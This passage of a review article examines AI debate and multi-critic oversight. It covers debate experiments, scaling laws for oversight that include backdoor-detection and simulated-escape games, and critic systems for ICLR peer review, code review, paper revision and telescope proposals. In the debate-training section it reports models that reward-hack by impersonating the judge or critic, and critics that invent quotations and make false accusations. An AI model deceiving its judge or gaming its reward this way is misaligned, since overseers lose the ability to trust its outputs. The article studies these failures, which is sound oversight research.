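Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. Most of the models already knew the answer, so they could learn little from the debate, which also exposed them to a well-argued case for the false statement. When Carro and colleagues first prompted judges to hold a true or false belief about the topic, accuracy started near 50 percent. Debate then raised it to 60.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 60.9 percent for GPT-4o, but did little for the other three large models. The paper's title therefore generalizes too broadly across models.

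Combining human judges' votes after the debate gave 62.5 percent accuracy, or 65.3 percent with more weight on confident judges. Letting the judges discuss the debate before voting did not improve accuracy. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion favoured the majority even when it was wrong. A judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8 percent of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7 percent of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, although these judges also had different personas.

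### Resolving the disagreement

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues replaced competitive debate with cooperation. Two expert models that disagree read each other's arguments and look for the crux, the premise or step that their disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. After they agree, or after five turns, a weaker judge reads the exchange and answers the question.

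The test used 620 difficult exam questions, mostly at graduate level, that exactly one of the two experts answered correctly. The judges were GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Each expert argues separately | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
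| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger expert alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points, but debate was a weak baseline. One of the two experts was always right, so a judge choosing between them at random would have scored 50 percent. For GPT-4o and Claude, reading two separate arguments worked better than either debate or disagreement resolution. Trusting the stronger expert would have worked better still, though a supervisor may not know which expert is stronger.

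The judge also did little overseeing. When the experts agreed, as they nearly always did by the end, GPT-4o mini adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The score therefore mostly measures how often two experts settle on the truth when both are honest, as Jiang and colleagues assume. If a deceptive expert persuaded the other, nobody would be left to object. With stronger judges, debate instead did better by about 3 points.

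### The gap between judge and debater

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight fares as the overseen model becomes stronger. They used Elo ratings, the system chess uses to compare players. An overseer rated *E<sub>G</sub>* beats an opponent rated *E<sub>H</sub>* with probability

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E<sub>H</sub>* − *E<sub>G</sub>*)/400</sup>),

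so an overseer 400 points behind wins 9 percent of the time. Each model received separate ratings as overseer and as opponent in four games. The researchers then fitted how these ratings change with a model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences.

From these fits, they calculated the chance of success when the final model's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's. They allowed oversight in stages, with each newly trusted model overseeing a stronger one, and counted success only if every stage succeeded. The estimates were 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for finding the hidden killer in the party game Mafia, 10.0 percent for detecting a backdoor in code and 9.4 percent for preventing a simulated escape. Debate's estimate is not directly comparable with the others, because a judge who guesses wins half of all debates, while random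 players almost never win the other games. Debate's success rate is only 1.7 points above guessing, and it approaches 50 percent as the rating gap grows.

More encouragingly, Engels and colleagues found that models with greater general ability were better judges but no better at misleading judges as debaters. This held on a test of common misconceptions and two other sets of questions, but not on a fourth. However, the debaters were prompted rather than trained for the task, and training might make them much more persuasive.

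### Training the debaters to win

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested the incentives in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the model's reward, *r*, was the share that accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was 1 − *r*. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

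Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, and by late in training nearly all its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without it, and stayed near its peak as training continued. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3 percent. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because on tasks without an answer key a developer can't tell when to stop training.

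Here the criticism improved the answers themselves, since accuracy was measured on the model's solutions before any debate or selection. Training the critic seems to have been essential, as untrained critics did no better than no critic in preliminary tests. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the reward had more influence than the prompt, and the critic learned to attack them anyway.

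The same incentive encouraged critics to cheat. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads players to deceive the judge unless the rules restrain them.

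### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement may come from differences in what judges already know. The hidden passages in Khan and colleagues' work gave judges information they lacked. Debates about unfamiliar technology probably did the same for people, but most of the models judging those debates already knew the facts.

Whether the judge can check an argument probably matters too. If a critic offers an input that makes a program fail, a judge that understands code can trace what happens. Gemma 3 4B is very unlikely to be able to check a dispute over graduate-level physics. Jiang and colleagues also kept only questions on which two strong models disagreed, where the case for the wrong answer is likely to be unusually plausible. Their debaters could not concede, whereas the critic in the experiments on code and puzzles could agree with a correct answer.

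Another possible explanation is the size of the capability gap. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are moderately stronger than the judge, because a judge close to their level needs no help and a much weaker one can't evaluate the arguments. The people in their study don't fit this pattern well, because they benefited even though their gap was presumably the largest. But people also differ from models in other ways, and none of these experiments varied the gap while holding everything else constant.

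The results on rebuttals are easier to reconcile. Replies to the critic made no difference on code and puzzles. In the mathematics training, letting the solver reply helped only with the weakened judge, where the critic had learned to make false accusations. Replies are most useful against such accusations, and critics not trained to win probably make fewer of them.

All these tests use questions with right answers. The mathematics study and the study on code and puzzles both leave open whether their findings extend to less clear-cut tasks. In a debate about a short story, it isn't clear what would count as a lie. Two debaters could each defend a different ending with true statements about the text, and the judge would still have to decide which ending is better.

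## Evidence from peer review, code review and research systems

Organisations now use multi-critic systems on work that has no answer key, such as peer reviews, software and research papers. Most published figures come from the people who built the systems, and few come from studies with a control group.

### A randomised trial with peer reviewers

The strongest evidence comes from a trial at the ICLR conference in 2025. Authors often complain that peer reviews are vague, so Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, built a system that comments on the reviews. They randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews to receive feedback. Every step uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

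1. Two copies of the model separately read the paper and the review. Each drafts comments on vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answers and unprofessional remarks.
2. An aggregator merges the two lists.
3. Another copy checks the comments for accuracy and clarity, and removes trivial ones.
4. A formatter pairs each comment with the passage it concerns.
5. Four automatic tests check, for instance, that the feedback is constructive and doesn't just repeat the review. If it fails, the pipeline runs once more, and after a second failure the reviewer receives nothing.

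The first two copies act as the critics, the aggregator and the checking model share the leader's job, and the human reviewer makes the revisions. Unlike the leader in CritiCS, this system can pass a draft as needing no changes, as it did for 2,692 reviews. It never edits a review itself.

Reviewers revised 26.6 percent of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4 percent of those in the control group. This comparison slightly favours the system by leaving out 3,521 reviews that were selected for feedback but received none, mostly because they were already good. With those included, the revision rate was at least 22.4 percent, so the feedback led to at least 13 additional revisions per 100 selected reviews.

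It is less certain whether the revisions were better. Two AI researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases. But Thakkar and colleagues drew these cases only from reviews whose writers had received three or four comments and adopted more than 60 percent of them. Nobody rated revisions from the control group, and reviewers who revise without feedback may improve their reviews too. Zou and Thakkar write in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* that the feedback improved quality in 89 percent of cases, which is a broader claim than the test supports. Revised reviews were also 80 words longer on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier work in which length biased people's judgements of reviews.

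The effects across the full randomised groups were small. Selection for feedback made reviews 14 words longer, authors' replies 6 percent longer and reviewers' responses to those replies 5.5 percent longer. The exchanges may have been longer because the discussion was better or because there was more to answer. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly.

A reviewer can act on a comment without clearly improving the review. In one example, a reviewer asked how the method performed on Llama, and the system pointed out that the paper already reported results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset instead. The new question is more specific, but the paper may already have addressed the original concern.

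Reviewers were lukewarm about the feedback. In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 people who had received it. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated it 4.51 for relevance, 4.24 for usefulness and 3.88 for being constructive, and only the relevance rating was significantly above the midpoint. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise their reviews. About 57 percent of respondents had revised a review, roughly twice the rate in the trial, so the survey probably attracted people who were unusually willing to act on the feedback.

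### Code review at Anthropic

Programmers propose changes to shared code, called pull requests, and someone usually checks each one before it is added. OpenAI's CriticGPT wrote critiques of code for human raters, whereas Anthropic's Code Review, released in March 2026, comments on changes that are about to go into use. According to Anthropic's documentation, several agents examine a change in parallel, each looking for a different type of problem. A verification step then tests each suspected bug against what the code does. The system removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments.

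The filter lets the critics use a lower threshold for objecting. Suppose three critics together object to 66 percent of flawed changes and 27 percent of sound ones. If the verifier keeps 90 percent of the valid objections and 10 percent of the mistaken ones, the programmer sees objections to 59 percent of flawed changes and 3 percent of sound ones. This works only if the verifier can identify false alarms, which is easier when it can check how the code behaves.

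Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 percent. The review system found problems in 31 percent of changes under 50 lines and 84 percent of changes over 1,000 lines, where it found an average of 7.5 problems per change. In one case, it flagged a single-line change that would have broken a service's authentication. The engineer said afterwards that they would have missed the problem.

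Engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect. The true rate of false alarms may be higher, because a busy engineer can ignore a bad comment without marking it. The figure also leaves out bugs the system missed. More comments are useful only if they lead to better software. Anthropic also sells the product it is reporting on.

Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, gives figures closer to that outcome. Claude writes about 90 percent of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. From June to September 2026, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, while the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40 percent. If merges had exactly doubled and the share undone had fallen by exactly 40 percent, the team would still have undone 20 percent more changes in total.

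This before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the critics. The team also relies on automatic tests, a separate security review and gradual releases, and its models may have improved over the summer. A count of reversals includes only the faults that someone noticed and chose to undo.

All the critics in this process are copies of Claude, so they may share blind spots. For *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer who blogs as paddo (2026) searched five weeks of logs for cases where another company's model reviewed a change after Claude did. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 such reviews. But those 29 reviews covered only about ten changes, and 12 of them were of the same change. Some of the bugs were in code that programmers had added after Claude's review. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong.

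The logs also don't include a second review by Claude as a control. *When Does a Second Model Help?* used a similar control and found no significant advantage for other companies' models.

### Automatic revision of rejected papers

In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe a system that revises a research paper and its code without a person approving the changes. They tested it on 25 rejected and five borderline ICLR papers. An AI reviewer searches the literature and lists a paper's weaknesses. Another agent, the scientist, then changes the code, runs new experiments and rewrites the text. The scientist has a record of earlier rounds, but the reviewer sees only the current version, so it can't reward a paper for following its earlier advice. Five rounds cost about $65 per paper.

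The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution (85 percent), such as missing experiments or unclear writing. It resolved only two of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself, such as a lack of novelty. The low second figure is partly due to the instructions, which required the scientist to keep the central contribution and record a weakness as unresolved if fixing it would mean replacing that contribution.

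The critic seems to have been right about many of these remaining weaknesses. Vats and colleagues checked the 17 objections to ideas that survived every round. Fourteen cited specific earlier work, and in every case that work existed and supported the objection.

Weak ideas are hard to fix, which limits how much such loops could help rejected papers in general. Vats and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify the criticisms of 500 rejected papers, and it attributed 35 percent of the rejections to the idea and another 17 percent to both idea and execution. By that estimate, about half of rejected papers would still have a central problem even with better experiments and writing.

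The AI reviewer gave the original papers an average of 5.37 points and the best version of each paper an average of 6.53. The difference includes the effect of selecting the best version as well as the effect of revision. The average scores of ten randomly chosen papers, shown in the table, give a rough idea of how much selection adds.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 5.3 |
| After round 1 | 5.0 |
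| After round 2 | 5.1 |
| After round 3 | 5.8 |
| After round 4 | 5.7 |
| After round 5 | 5.8 |
| Best version of each paper | 6.6 |

The final versions scored 0.5 points higher than the originals, and the best versions scored 1.3 points higher. So more than half of the 1.3-point gain came from picking each paper's highest score.

A separate system, Stanford Reviewer, also scored the revised papers higher, by 0.65 points for the best versions. This makes it less likely that the scientist merely learned to raise one reviewer's scores, although no human rated the revised papers.

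As a control, Vats and colleagues had the scientist revise papers under a fixed prompt to find and correct its own weaknesses. These papers improved much less. But the only scores came from the AI reviewer whose advice guided the other papers, so they may partly reflect that reviewer's preferences. Stanford Reviewer did not score the control papers. The experiment also lacks a control in which the scientist receives a review of a different paper.

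### Redundant reviewers of telescope proposals

Using more than two reviewers did not clearly help in *AstroReview* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a system for judging and revising requests for telescope time. In early tests, additional reviewers mostly repeated the same comments, so the system used only two, both copies of Qwen 2.5 72B. A meta-reviewer combined their reports and made a decision, and a verifier corrected errors in the result.

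The test used abstracts of accepted proposals for the Hubble Space Telescope. Observatories seldom publish rejected proposals, so Wang and colleagues made weak ones from the accepted abstracts by deleting and shuffling sentences and replacing details such as instrument names with vague phrases. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions, with the average of the two groups in the last column.

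| System | Original abstracts | Damaged abstracts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 79.8 | 58.5 | 69.1 |
| Two reviewers and a meta-reviewer | 80.5 | 48.2 | 64.3 |
| The same with a verifier | 87.1 | 46.7 | 66.9 |

The full system correctly approved the most accepted proposals, but it also approved more of the damaged ones, and was wrong on over half of them. A single reviewer was more accurate overall. Wang and colleagues argue that the damaged abstracts still describe good science, which may be why the system approved them. Proposals that a committee had turned down would be a fairer test.

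Wang and colleagues also ran a revision loop with a single reviewer. After one revision, the share of proposals the reviewer accepted rose from about 33 to 99 percent, while the average score fell by about a point. They treat both changes as improvements, which makes sense only if a lower score is better, but elsewhere they define improvement as an increase in the score.

The reviewer accepted 99 percent of proposals, so it was no longer separating good ones from bad ones. It also had access to recent drafts and reviews, the same arrangement in which Pan and colleagues' judge gave essays inflated scores. No astronomer checked the revised proposals, even though some of the advice could lead the writer to invent details. One review comment asked the writer to name the instrument, which the researchers had removed from the abstract, so a model without that information could only guess.

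In this loop, when the reviewer did not identify the exact passage at fault, the writing agent often changed unrelated passages, including correct ones. Wang and colleagues report that requiring the reviewer to quote the passage made revisions much more precise, but they give no figures.

### Comments and unattended changes

The ICLR system let reviewers decide whether to adopt each comment. They adopted about 18 percent of its roughly 70,000 comments, according to a count by Claude. However, reviewers who revised at all adopted two-thirds of the comments they received. Nearly nine-tenths of the unused comments went to reviewers who changed nothing. Some of them may not have had time, though one respondent to the survey by Chen and colleagues blamed laziness. A human filter therefore blocks some bad suggestions but also leaves some good ones unused.

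An automatic reviser leaves fewer suggestions unused, but no person filters out the false alarms. In AppliedScientist, the scientist can run an experiment to check a suggestion. AstroReview's writing agent has no such check on its changes, because the version Wang and colleagues tested left out the planned literature search and telescope simulations.

Automated code review is moving from commenting on code towards approving and fixing it without a person. Anthropic's code review product leaves approval to a person, but in the Claude Code team's own process a model estimates the risk of each change, and some changes need no human approval. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, describes a reviewer finding a problem and an agent fixing it before the programmer returns to the work.

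Such a loop may not stop on its own. One pull request at Anthropic went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. In paddo's own system, which has no round limit, each round on one large change found more bugs in refund handling, some of which the previous round's fixes may have introduced.

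A limit on rounds makes sense even if most fixes are sound. If each round has a 1 percent chance of introducing a serious bug that later rounds miss, the chance of at least one such bug is 3 percent after three rounds and 39 percent after fifty. Software teams can reduce this risk with tests and can often undo a bad change. A research paper or a story has fewer such safeguards, so a mistake is more likely to reach the reader.
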